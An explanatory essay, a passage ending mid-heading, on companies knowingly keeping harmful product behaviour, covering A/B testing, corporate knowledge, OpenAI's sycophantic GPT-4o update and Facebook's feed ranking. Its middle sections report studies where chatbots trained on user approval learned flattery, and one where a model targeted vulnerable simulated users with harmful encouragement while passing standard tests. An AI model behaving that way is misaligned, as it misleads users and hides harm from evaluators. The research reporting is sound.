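# Known Harmful Behaviour in Released AI Systems: Why Companies Keep It and What They Owe

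## What counts as knowingly shipping a harmful behaviour?

Companies that run social networks and chatbots constantly change their products and measure how people respond. Sometimes their staff discover that a product does harm nobody designed, such as feeding anger or encouraging a delusion, and that removing the harm would reduce usage or revenue. Some companies have then kept the behaviour. Courts, regulators and the public ask whether the company knew, which is hard to settle because different people in a large organisation may each hold a piece of the information, and nobody may ever put the pieces together.

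A case from April 2025 shows the difficulty. OpenAI had prepared an update to GPT-4o, the language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. Some expert testers reported that the new version "felt" slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI released it. The update turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered and validated people at the expense of truth or their own interests, and even fuelled anger and urged impulsive acts. Within days OpenAI began restoring the old version, and it conceded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the release had been a mistake.

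A company knowingly ships a harmful behaviour when five conditions hold together:

1. Nobody at the company set out to cause the harm.
2. The behaviour does harm someone, whether a user or a third party.
3. The company had evidence of the harm when it decided to release or keep the product.
4. The company could have removed the behaviour or reduced it.
5. The likely cost to usage or revenue weighed in the decision to keep it.

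A company that had no evidence of the harm was careless, and one that had evidence but wasn't influenced by usage or revenue may only have judged safety poorly. Commercial cost need not have been the only reason for the decision, but it must have been one of them. The ChatGPT update is a borderline case under this definition. Nobody wanted the model to flatter users, OpenAI could have held the update back, and users' approval decided the matter, but the only evidence before release was that a few testers felt uneasy.

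### How companies test a release

Much of the evidence about a product, and most estimates of what a company would lose by making a fix, come from A/B tests. The company randomly assigns users to different versions of the product and compares what they do. Because the assignment is random, any difference too large to be chance must come from the change. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) records what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities know about A/B testing. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 such tests a year, and a typical one lasts between three days and three months.

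The results are engagement metrics, which measure how much people use a product, such as daily active users, clicks, likes and return visits. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, tests its chatbot characters this way. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes week-long trials that typically put 10 per cent of traffic in each group. The trials track "breadth", the average share of periods in the week in which a user engages at all, and "depth", the average amount of engagement among users who engage. The paper reports a lift for each, which is the percentage change from the control group's average to the test group's, so a breadth of 0.25 against 0.20 would be a lift of 25 per cent. The best versions gained 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth. Both figures rise whether a person returns every night for good company or because they cannot stop.

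A short test can also give a misleading estimate of what a company will lose by fixing a behaviour. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or "tabloid-style", watch time was 0.5 per cent lower after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in the comparison group. The experts convened by Sigerson and colleagues thought such reversals were rare in general but more common for changes to content quality. The fifth condition therefore concerns the loss a company expected, even if it never occurred.

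Failing a launch-blocking test stops a release, while other tests only track progress from version to version. At Meta, a new character model must pass both an automated safety evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI also had launch-blocking tests, but these mostly covered direct harms by malicious users. It used its tests for hallucination (false statements made with confidence) mainly to track progress, and its release process had no test for sycophancy.

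Guardrail metrics, which a change is not supposed to worsen, fall between blocking and tracking. The company chooses what they protect. In a worked example in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), the success metric is minutes of music played and the guardrail is minutes of podcasts played, so the guardrail protects another kind of usage. Breaching a guardrail does not always stop a change. In *AgentX* (2026), a design for automating improvements to recommender systems, a breach sends the change to a human reviewer, and the change may still proceed "provided the gain is large enough to justify the externality". A reviewer in that position can see both evidence of a harm and what the company would give up by avoiding it.

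### Hard cases

Some companies cause harm on purpose. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and give their best pollution readings during it, an example that *Functional Corporate Knowledge* (Diamantis, 2019) uses in studying what companies can be said to know. That deceit was deliberate, so it falls outside the definition. Social media is less clear-cut. In New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, the judge found that the company "knowingly designed" its platforms to maximise engagement, including in ways that harm teenagers (First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). Meta intended features such as autoplay and endless scroll, and the judge reasoned that anxiety and lost sleep were a highly probable result of pursuing engagement. "Unintended" can therefore mean only that the harm was not the aim, even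 if people foresaw it. Lack of intent also becomes a weaker excuse over time. Witnesses testified that an internal report had described such features as "addictive-like" as early as 2018.

A harm that nobody looked for fails the evidence condition, which gives companies a reason not to look. As Diamantis points out, the internal audits that help a company prevent wrongdoing can also produce the knowledge that makes its conduct a crime. A company that never thought to look is negligent at most, but one that declined to look because it suspected what it would find is much closer to one that knew. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April update, so it cannot claim that the idea was new.

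Withdrawing a product can't count as a fix, because a company can always do that and the fourth condition would then rule nothing out. The New Mexico judge took up Meta's own analogy of a polluting factory, where a court may order the owner to stop the emissions without ordering the factory's demolition. By that reasoning, a fix is a change that leaves the product working. Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on algorithms, listed several such changes Meta could make, including giving safety and well-being more weight in ranking, asking users more often what they value, and measuring value over the long run. Chatbot developers can reduce hallucination but not eliminate it, so they have a fix only for the share of false statements that known methods would prevent.

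A company that discloses a fault at launch still ships it knowingly, and the disclosure is evidence that it knew. Disclosure may let users protect themselves if they see it. Meta publishes reports on how common violations of its rules are, but the First Judicial District Court found them inadequate as a warning. The home page of Meta's website had no direct link to the section containing the reports, and new users were not shown a link when they signed up. An expert witness, Nathaniel Lubin, testified that the reports measure Meta's success at detecting problems, not how often users encounter them. A notice to users also doesn't help the schools and hospitals that deal with the consequences.

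When a company only partly fixes a harmful behaviour, the harm that remains has to be tested against the five conditions again. General Motors (GM) fitted its Chevrolet Cobalt with an ignition switch that slipped too easily out of position, which stalled the car and disabled the airbags. Valukas (2014), whose law firm GM hired to investigate, told the US Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* that the engineer responsible approved a stiffer switch in 2006 but kept the old part number. Accident data then differed sharply between earlier and later cars, and for years investigators could not see why. That kind of confusion is less likely at a software company, because a team that halves a harm has usually had to measure how much of it remains.

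### When an organisation knows

The same switch shows how a company can hold knowledge that never reaches anyone who can act on it. GM's engineers knew in 2004 and 2005 that the Cobalt stalled. They did not understand that a stall of this kind also disabled the airbags, so they treated it as an inconvenience and argued over whether a repair was worth the money. GM's own databases held information that would have helped them make the link, and people outside the company had made the link by 2007. According to GM's chairman in DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report*, the chief executive, Mary Barra, and two senior colleagues learned of the problem only after the decision to recall the cars in January 2014.

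Diamantis uses a sum to distinguish information from knowledge. Someone who receives $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 has all the information needed to say whether the total comes to five dollars, but does not know until they add the amounts (the total is $4.94). *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* gives a corporate example, set in a bank. One teller knows that a customer withdrew $5,500, a teller at another branch knows of another $5,500 withdrawal, and a third employee knows that the bank must report cash transactions above $10,000. The same customer made both withdrawals, but nobody knows that the bank has a report to file.

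When employees each know only a piece of something, Diamantis proposes to decide whether the company knows it by asking how much it would have cost to bring the pieces together, and whether similar companies have systems that do so. This test falls between two extremes. Counting only what some single employee knows would let a company protect itself by scattering information, while counting everything that follows from what all its employees know would make it omniscient, which is absurd. The cost question counts against large platforms when the pieces are test results, since they already pay for systems that collect and compare thousands of experiments.

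Philosophers also ask whose knowledge counts as a group's knowledge. Kallestrup (2022), in *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited*, considers the view that a group knows something when enough of its "operative members", those with authority to decide, know it. Kallestrup also argues that some group knowledge exceeds anything the members know individually. Members can also know something that their group does not. In an example from LSE's *Who Knows?*, every juror knows from reliable hearsay that the defendant caused an accident, but the jury does not know it because the judge has told them to disregard the hearsay. When people in a launch meeting consider only metrics, they exclude their testers' misgivings in much the same way, but without the rule of fairness that justifies excluding the hearsay.

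A workable standard for products is that a company knows of a harm if the person who made the decision had the finding, or if a team responsible for looking for such harms had it and normal reporting would have passed it up to that person. The blame differs because an executive who read the finding made a choice, while one who never received it oversaw an organisational failure, which may have been convenient.

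### Suspicion, measured effect and established cause

Findings also differ in strength. By 2011 GM's staff knew that airbags had failed in a pattern of Cobalt crashes, and they had a serious suspicion that the switch was to blame. Valukas found no urgency in the response. GM understood the cause only in 2013, after an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer had taken switches apart and compared them. It then took another ten months to recall the car.

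A measured effect lies between the two. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long on average. Romantic messages may prolong conversations, or people already engaged in a long conversation may be more likely to express romantic interest. The logs cannot separate these explanations, but an A/B test could. Companies are better placed than outside researchers to run one, because they can randomise what users see and measure harm as well as engagement.

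Outsiders mostly work from surveys. In 2023, New Mexico high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 25 per cent more likely to have attempted suicide than those who used it less, but unhappy teenagers may use social media more. The state's expert, Zachary Ward, adjusted for the other influences that the survey recorded and estimated that one in ten of the state's 11- to 17-year-olds had a mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. Meta's experts answered that the research does not definitively establish a cause. The judge thought their approach too restrictive and accepted Ward's. But Ward could adjust only for what the survey asked about, and his estimate is for social media as a whole, not Instagram alone.

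A measured effect is enough to meet the evidence condition, because proof of cause can take years and the harm continues in the meantime. Suspicion alone doesn't meet the condition unless the company could easily have tested it and chose not to.

### What a company can do with a finding

A rollback, which replaces the released version with an earlier one, is the most complete response short of withdrawal. A mitigation reduces the harm but leaves its source in place. OpenAI used both in April 2025. Late one Sunday night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, and the next day it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. It published explanations that week.

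A company can also warn the people at risk in time for them to act, or disclose the problem more widely to regulators, researchers and the press, though a disclosure that no user reads doesn't count as a warning. It can study the problem further, which is harder to judge from outside because an honest investigation and a stalling one look alike for the first few months. GM's investigation ran for years. Finally, the company can stay silent, which leaves the fewest traces and usually comes to light through a lawsuit or a leak.

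### How far to trust the evidence

Court findings deserve the most weight because a judge or jury has heard both sides question the witnesses, and a judge gives reasons for the findings. They can still be overturned on appeal, and Meta has said it will appeal the New Mexico ruling, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. Findings also depend on the wording of the legal test. For example, New Mexico's public nuisance statute requires that the defendant acted "knowingly", but the older judge-made version of the claim does not.

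Company admissions rank next as evidence, and are most credible when they damage the company. OpenAI had little to gain from saying that it had no release test for sycophancy, so that statement is easy to believe. Its claim that it responded immediately deserves more caution. Valukas's inquiry is about as reliable as a company admission. His firm interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents, but GM chose the investigators.

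Leaked documents show what employees wrote when they did not expect the public to read it. But the leaker chooses what to take, and a slide may give one team's opinion that colleagues rejected the next day. A document is stronger evidence once a court has admitted it and witnesses have explained it under oath. Journalism that relies on anonymous staff ranks lower, since readers cannot tell how involved the source was in the decision or whether the source holds a grudge.

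Allegations in complaints rank lowest. Lawyers write complaints to win cases, and even when they quote real documents, they choose the quotations. An allegation can move up, as many of New Mexico's claims against Meta did. The state filed them in December 2023, and by August 2026 a judge had adopted them as findings.

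## How does a company build a behaviour it did not intend, and why does removing it cost usage?

A company cannot directly measure whether a post or a chatbot's answer did someone good, so it measures a stand-in, called a proxy, such as comments or thumbs-ups, and tunes its software to produce more of them. Software that tries a huge number of ways to raise a proxy will find some that do nothing for users and some that hurt them. These can end up in the product without anyone at the company having thought of them.

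### A feed ranked by predicted reactions

A feed-ranking model trained on people's past behaviour estimates how likely each person is to like, share or comment on each post. The software multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen, adds the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. From 2018, Facebook ranked its News Feed to increase "meaningful social interactions", a weighted count of actions like these.

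Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feed ranks posts by a formula in which a like counts for 1 and a comment for 5, because commenting takes more effort and so looks like a better sign of interest. The formula counts angry and kind comments the same. A friend's holiday photo has a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a comment, so it scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. A misleading post about immigrants has a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 5 per cent chance of a comment, mostly from people arguing, so it scores 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29. The misleading post appears above the photo, even though more people would like the photo.

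The effect then compounds. More people see the post at the top, so it collects more comments, and those comments become training data for the next version of the model. Publishers notice which posts reach the most people and write more like them. After some months the feed is angrier, although nobody intended this and the ranking formula has no term for anger. The company can lower the weight on comments or demote posts that start arguments, but either change will probably reduce comments, which its engineers built the ranking to increase.

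### A chatbot trained on several scores

A language model first learns to predict text. Later in training, it writes answers, a program scores them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. Each source of scores is called a reward signal. Developers usually combine several, such as one for accuracy and one for what users like, and the weight given to each determines what the model learns when they conflict.

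For example, a chatbot could give either a candid or a flattering answer to someone who has shown it a weak business plan. The candid answer might score 0.8 on quality and 0.5 on approval, and the flattering one 0.6 on quality and 0.9 on approval. If approval has weight *w* and quality has weight 1 − *w*, the candid answer totals 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering answer totals 0.6 + 0.3*w*.

| Weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
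|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 1/3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

When the weight on approval is above one third, training favours the flattering answer. That threshold is the candid answer's lead on quality divided by the sum of that lead and the flattering answer's lead on approval, or 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4). It differs between pairs of answers, and as the weight rises, training favours flattery first in pairs that are close on quality. An engineer who raises the weight gradually therefore sees no sudden change. The balance can also shift when something else weakens the quality signal. OpenAI believes roughly this happened in April 2025, when it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

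A small difference in reward can produce a large change in behaviour. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train on people's preferences. In the idealised version, training multiplies each answer's probability by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is how hard the developer optimises, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. With an approval weight of 0.4, the flattering answer above has a reward of 0.72, against 0.68 for the other answer. If those are the only two answers and the model starts out flattering 10 per cent of the time, it will flatter 45 per cent of the time at *β* = 50 and 86 per cent at *β* = 100. A model that never flattered would not start, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

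The bias towards agreement comes from people. According to the history in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), earlier researchers found in the preference data used for training that people were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's views. Ordinary users' ratings lean the same way. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that real conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general.

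Meta has trained a chatbot on users' approval and tested it on the public. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, took the idea from recommender systems, which have long learned from clicks and likes. They built a model to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart emoji, which about one message in a thousand received. They then trained three otherwise identical chatbots with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on predicted hearts, and ran each on at least a million prompts from real users. Hearts rose by 9.7 per cent at a weight of 0.1 and 28 per cent at 0.3. Helpfulness scores fell by 4 and 16 per cent, and safety scores also fell. The heart predictor tended to give lower scores to justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

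The chatbot with the highest weight also learned to end conversations, which nobody had planned, because people often leave a heart when they say goodbye. It sometimes answered "Bye!" turn after turn to users who had not finished. This habit was fairly harmless, but it arose the same way flattery does.

### Can a model treat vulnerable users differently?

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a small Llama model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by another language model. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist to people tempted by things like drugs or theft. Some of these users gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. Even when they were only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background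 and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to stop the behaviour but improved the test scores, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the problem was shrinking.

Often, though, a model cannot tell what a user wants. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a model on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. Before this training, the model cleared 34 per cent of the posters whom readers had blamed. Every extra ten percentage points of validation-seekers in the training population raised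 that figure by three or four points, and with no validation-seekers it didn't rise at all. The trained model still distinguished guilty posters from innocent ones as well as before, but it was more likely to clear both. The share of guilty posters it cleared rose almost as much among those who asked to be told if they were wrong (11 points) as among those who made no request (13 points).

When Zhang and colleagues stated the users' goals during training, the model told users seeking validation that they were in the right at least 96 per cent of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other users. Its behaviour towards users therefore depends on the information it has about them. A chatbot that remembers its users has a lot of this information, which brings it closer to the targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

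Both experiments used simulated users and small models, and the other evidence is more piecemeal. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the models were particularly likely to endorse a false belief when the user's message expressed sadness. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes how a model can gradually drift from its usual character when emotionally vulnerable users confide in it. In one conversation, a model encouraged a user's growing isolation and missed a possible allusion to suicide.

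The direction of the difference can even be accidental. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) tested reward models, the programs that score answers during training, on identical answers paired with different kinds of user. ArmoRM scored the answers highest when they were paired with distressed and vulnerable users, while Skywork scored those lowest. A developer who uses either model also adopts a policy towards distressed people, probably without knowing it.

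### Why a trial can miss the harm

Suppose that 0.035 per cent of users suffer some serious harm each week, such as a delusion that the chatbot feeds, and that an update doubles the rate to 0.07 per cent. (These rates are invented.) In a week-long A/B test with 10,000 people in each group, there would be about 3.5 cases on the old version and 7 on the new one, on average. The old version would produce seven or more cases by chance about one time in fifteen, so few managers would stop a launch over the difference. But across 800 million users, the update would harm another 280,000 people a week.

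A larger test could detect the doubling. By the usual statistical standards, about 67,000 people in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of doing so, and a company with 800 million users can easily run a test that size. Detecting a rise of a tenth would take about 4.7 million people per group. Meta's experiment with hearts shows how hard small rises are to detect. Hearts are nearly three times as common as the invented harm, yet even with a million prompts per version, the 9.7 per cent rise was only just statistically significant. So noise is a fair explanation for missing a slight worsening of a rare harm, but not for missing a doubling.

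Even a trial with a large sample will miss harmful cases if nobody counts them, and the usual engagement metrics can look good even when a user is delusional. Sycophancy, at least, can be measured. When participants rated chatbots on *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), their scores for highly sycophantic and less sycophantic bots differed by 2.32 standard deviations, a very large difference for psychology. A company could ask a sample of users questions like these in every trial.

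A company would still have to choose its measure carefully. Zhang and colleagues ran a common test of whether a model validates its users, and the score did not rise even though the share of at-fault posters the model cleared of blame had risen by between 6 and 25 percentage points. The test counts any warm reply as validation, even if it goes on to criticise. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that two well-known tests ranked the same models in opposite orders, with Google's Gemini the most sycophantic on one and the least on the other. Most testing also uses developer interfaces rather than the apps the public uses.

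Trials can also end too early. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and gave them to several models as background. The models often agreed with users more than they did without it. A trial that lasts only a few days or begins with an empty memory therefore tends to understate how sycophantic the product becomes. It can also miss delayed regret, since a user who falls out with a sister on a chatbot's advice may not regret it until the following year.

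### Do people prefer sycophantic models?

Users mostly prefer sycophantic answers, although the size of the preference depends on the alternative. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own life with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Those who used the sycophantic version ended up 25 per cent more convinced that they were in the right and 10 per cent less willing to make amends than those who used the other version. They nevertheless trusted it more, rated its answers 9 per cent higher for quality, and rated their likelihood of using it again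 13 per cent higher.

Those figures probably exaggerate what a company would lose by making its chatbot more balanced. According to the preprint of the same paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the non-sycophantic version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The 13 per cent is therefore the gap between a chatbot that sides with the user and one that condemns them, which no company is considering.

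For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots: a sycophantic one, a challenging one, and a neutral one that gave several perspectives without taking a side. They then asked which one people would like to keep talking to. People chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

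The same researchers also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. By the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. The difference in satisfaction was small, and it was no larger among people with weak social ties or agreeable personalities. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that personal traits made little difference to the harm. Sycophancy may therefore do a little damage to many people as well as serious damage to a few. If so, a company that looks only for the serious cases will miss most of the people affected.

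*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compares four versions of one OpenAI model, made with system prompts: an objective one that put accuracy first, a default one with the chatbot's ordinary behaviour, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one. Two hundred people discussed public policy with one of the versions, and another 198 used one to improve their emails. In the policy discussions, people rated the objective version lower than the default for satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41 out of 5) and trust (3.73 against 4.26), even though it had been instructed to be respectful. In the email task, people's final drafts were about equally good whichever version they used.

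### Do the harm and the engagement have one source?

If the quality that hurts people is also the one that brings them back, a company can't remove the harm without losing usage. There is good reason to expect some loss, because training kept the behaviour for raising the proxy, so removing it should lower the proxy. But a proxy for approval does not directly measure usage. Meta's heart-trained chatbots earned more hearts while asking about half as many follow-up questions and hurrying people to end conversations. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. But people who already like a product will both praise it and return to it, so that correlation does not show that winning more hearts would make users stay.

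Some sycophancy also brings a company no extra approval or usage. Naveed and Fain tested how well each version kept to the truth when a user kept pushing a false claim. The strongly sycophantic version ended up right 8.7 per cent of the time and the default 59.6 per cent, yet people found the default just as respectful, satisfying and trustworthy, and talked to it for as long. A company whose model had slipped towards the strong version could apparently return to the default without losing approval, though with only about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a small loss. The default was not very candid either, since it agreed with users' stated views between 72 and 80 per cent of the time on questions with two possible answers. Moving from the default to the objective version did lower approval.

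That drop in usage may come partly from how the model disagrees. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked being disagreed with or disliked the way the objective version did it. If the manner is the problem, a model could learn to listen better without giving in. Some measures of sycophancy confuse listening with giving in. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) rewrote human answers so that each began by showing that the writer had listened, and a standard measure flagged almost every rewritten answer as validating. But manner can't be the whole explanation. Ibrahim and colleagues gave their three chatbots identical instructions on tone and style, and most people still preferred the one that agreed with them.

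The evidence on how much people use candid chatbots is weaker than the evidence on how much they like them. In the policy discussions, people exchanged 3.57 messages with the objective version and 3.38 with the default, a difference that chance could easily explain, but the experiment capped each conversation at seven. In the three-week trial, people with the neutral or challenging chatbot were no more likely to drop out than those with the sycophantic one. However, they were paid, with a bonus for finishing, which gave them a reason to keep using a chatbot they didn't enjoy. These experiments show that candour lowers approval somewhat, but they don't establish that it reduces usage.

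An A/B test could show whether usage falls too. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement that is just large enough to stop training from making a model more sycophantic, and that otherwise changes the trained model as little as possible. A developer could train one version with the penalty and one without, then compare how many users of each are still coming back after three months.

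## What did Facebook learn about its News Feed, and which fixes did it refuse?

Facebook has run many experiments on its News Feed that measured harm as well as usage, and a leak made some of the results public. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed internal documents to the US financial regulator, and her lawyers gave Congress redacted copies, which news organisations obtained. The documents cover a 2018 change to the feed's ranking, the harm that staff traced to it and the fixes they proposed. Facebook adopted some of these fixes, weakened others and limited one of the most far-reaching to certain topics and countries.

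### A new goal for the feed

During 2017, people commented on, liked and reshared Facebook posts less, and they wrote fewer original posts, continuing a years-long decline. Hagey and Horwitz report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that staff feared users might eventually leave altogether. Staff never worked out why the figures had fallen, but they suspected video and other professionally made content was part of the reason.

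Facebook responded by ranking the feed to increase meaningful social interactions (MSI), and staff took little over a month to choose the weight for each type of interaction. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes how they did it. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. They also looked at experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, to predict how much more the recipients would post. A like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned five, a reply to an event invitation 15, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30. (Hagey and Horwitz give different values for event replies.) Facebook could then multiply the total by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

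A comment counted as significant if it contained at least about five different words. "You are a disgusting liar" would qualify, and it would earn nine points if it came from a stranger. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the internal note on the surveys did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change in January 2018 as a sacrifice. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it, because research suggested that interacting with friends was better for well-being than passive viewing. The change helped the business at first. In tests that August, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent fell, but Metz cites an internal note from 2019 that lists time spent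 on the feed among the gains. By early 2019, the ranking team had concluded that optimising for MSI no longer effectively increased sessions, the number of times people open Facebook.

### What staff found

In surveys in summer 2018, many users told Facebook that the quality of their feeds had fallen. That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were doing best. One post about things white people are "guilty of saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. Posts about self-care and animals did poorly. Peretti wrote that BuzzFeed's staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

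BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in complaining, but Facebook's own analysis supported its complaint. In November 2018 a researcher found that links to BuzzFeed received more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers. This correlation did not show that negative comments caused the clicks, since a provocative story can attract both. The researcher still warned that some publishers would exploit the pattern in ways that harmed their audience.

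Political parties had already adapted to the ranking change. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50 to 80 per cent. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Complaints from four countries are harder to dismiss than those from one, though politicians have an obvious motive to blame an algorithm for their own attacks.

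### Removing downstream MSI

Facebook's data scientists were particularly worried about reshares, where they found misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent". In April 2019 one of them proposed reducing the spread of deep reshares, meaning posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. The team later focused on a part of the ranking formula called downstream MSI.

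Most of the formula estimated what the viewer would do with a post, but one term, downstream MSI, estimated what other people would do with it as it was reshared. The higher that estimate, the higher the post ranked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a viewer's own likely reactions give a friend's photo 1.2 points and a rumour about a local minority 0.9. Few people would reshare the photo, so its downstream score is 0.1, while the rumour's is 0.8. The rumour appears first, by 1.7 points to 1.3, even though this viewer is less likely to react to it. Removing the downstream term would put the photo first without Facebook having to delete the rumour, decide whether it was true, or stop people from sharing it.

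In early tests on civic and health posts, weakening the term reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for those two categories in spring 2020, and it was also making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, then proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook go further. In an April 2020 memo about the briefing, she wrote, "Mark doesn't think we could go broad." She wrote that he was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

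The memo is a colleague's summary, so the wording may not be Zuckerberg's. But Stepanov wrote it at the time, for people who had to act on the decision, and had no evident reason to misreport it. If she was right, Facebook knew of the harm and had a fix that left the product working, but Zuckerberg made the fix conditional on how much it would reduce engagement. That meets the definition of knowingly shipping a harmful behaviour, at least for the kinds of post where staff had measured the harm.

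Hagey and Horwitz do not report how much the wider change would have reduced MSI. A drop in MSI might not have reduced usage, because the ranking team had concluded a year earlier that pursuing MSI no longer made people open Facebook more often. Zuckerberg may have been protecting a proxy that had already lost much of its commercial value.

Limiting the fix to civic and health posts also left gaps, because software first had to recognise those posts. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal note, says this software had low coverage of civic posts in many countries at risk of violence. Staff planned a month-long test in most of the highest-risk countries, excluding the US. One version removed downstream MSI from all content, another demoted reshares of reshares, and a third slowed posts that were moving quickly along a chain. Staff intended these measures for crises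 and planned to judge them by their effect on inflammatory content and misinformation, but also on MSI and sessions.

In August 2021, more than a year after Stepanov's briefing, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

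### The angry reaction

From 2017, Facebook counted each reaction emoji, including the angry face, as five likes. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that a staff member warned that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam and abuse. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the article's headline because Facebook had given all five new emojis the same weight. The criticism is fair, and it supports the view that nobody at Facebook intended to reward anger in particular.

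In 2018, Facebook lowered the weight of every emoji reaction in its News Feed ranking to that of four likes. Staff proposed in 2019 to count angry reactions for less than the others, or for nothing, but the company dropped a worldwide version of the plan at the last minute. In 2020 it cut all reactions to 1.5 likes, and that autumn it cut the angry one to zero. Data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active on Facebook as before.

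The angry reaction was too rare for its removal from the ranking to reduce usage much. Users clicked it 429 million times a week in 2020, compared with 63 billion likes. At 1.5 points each, angry reactions added about one point for every hundred from likes, and at the original five points they would have added about three. Facebook could probably have made the change years earlier without losing usage.

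Commercial cost therefore does not explain the delay well. A staff member attributed the 2019 decision to caution about treating one emotion differently from another. Staff also considered public relations. Metz quotes a July 2020 note in which they asked the communications department whether a weight of zero or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable".

### What Facebook changed around the 2020 election

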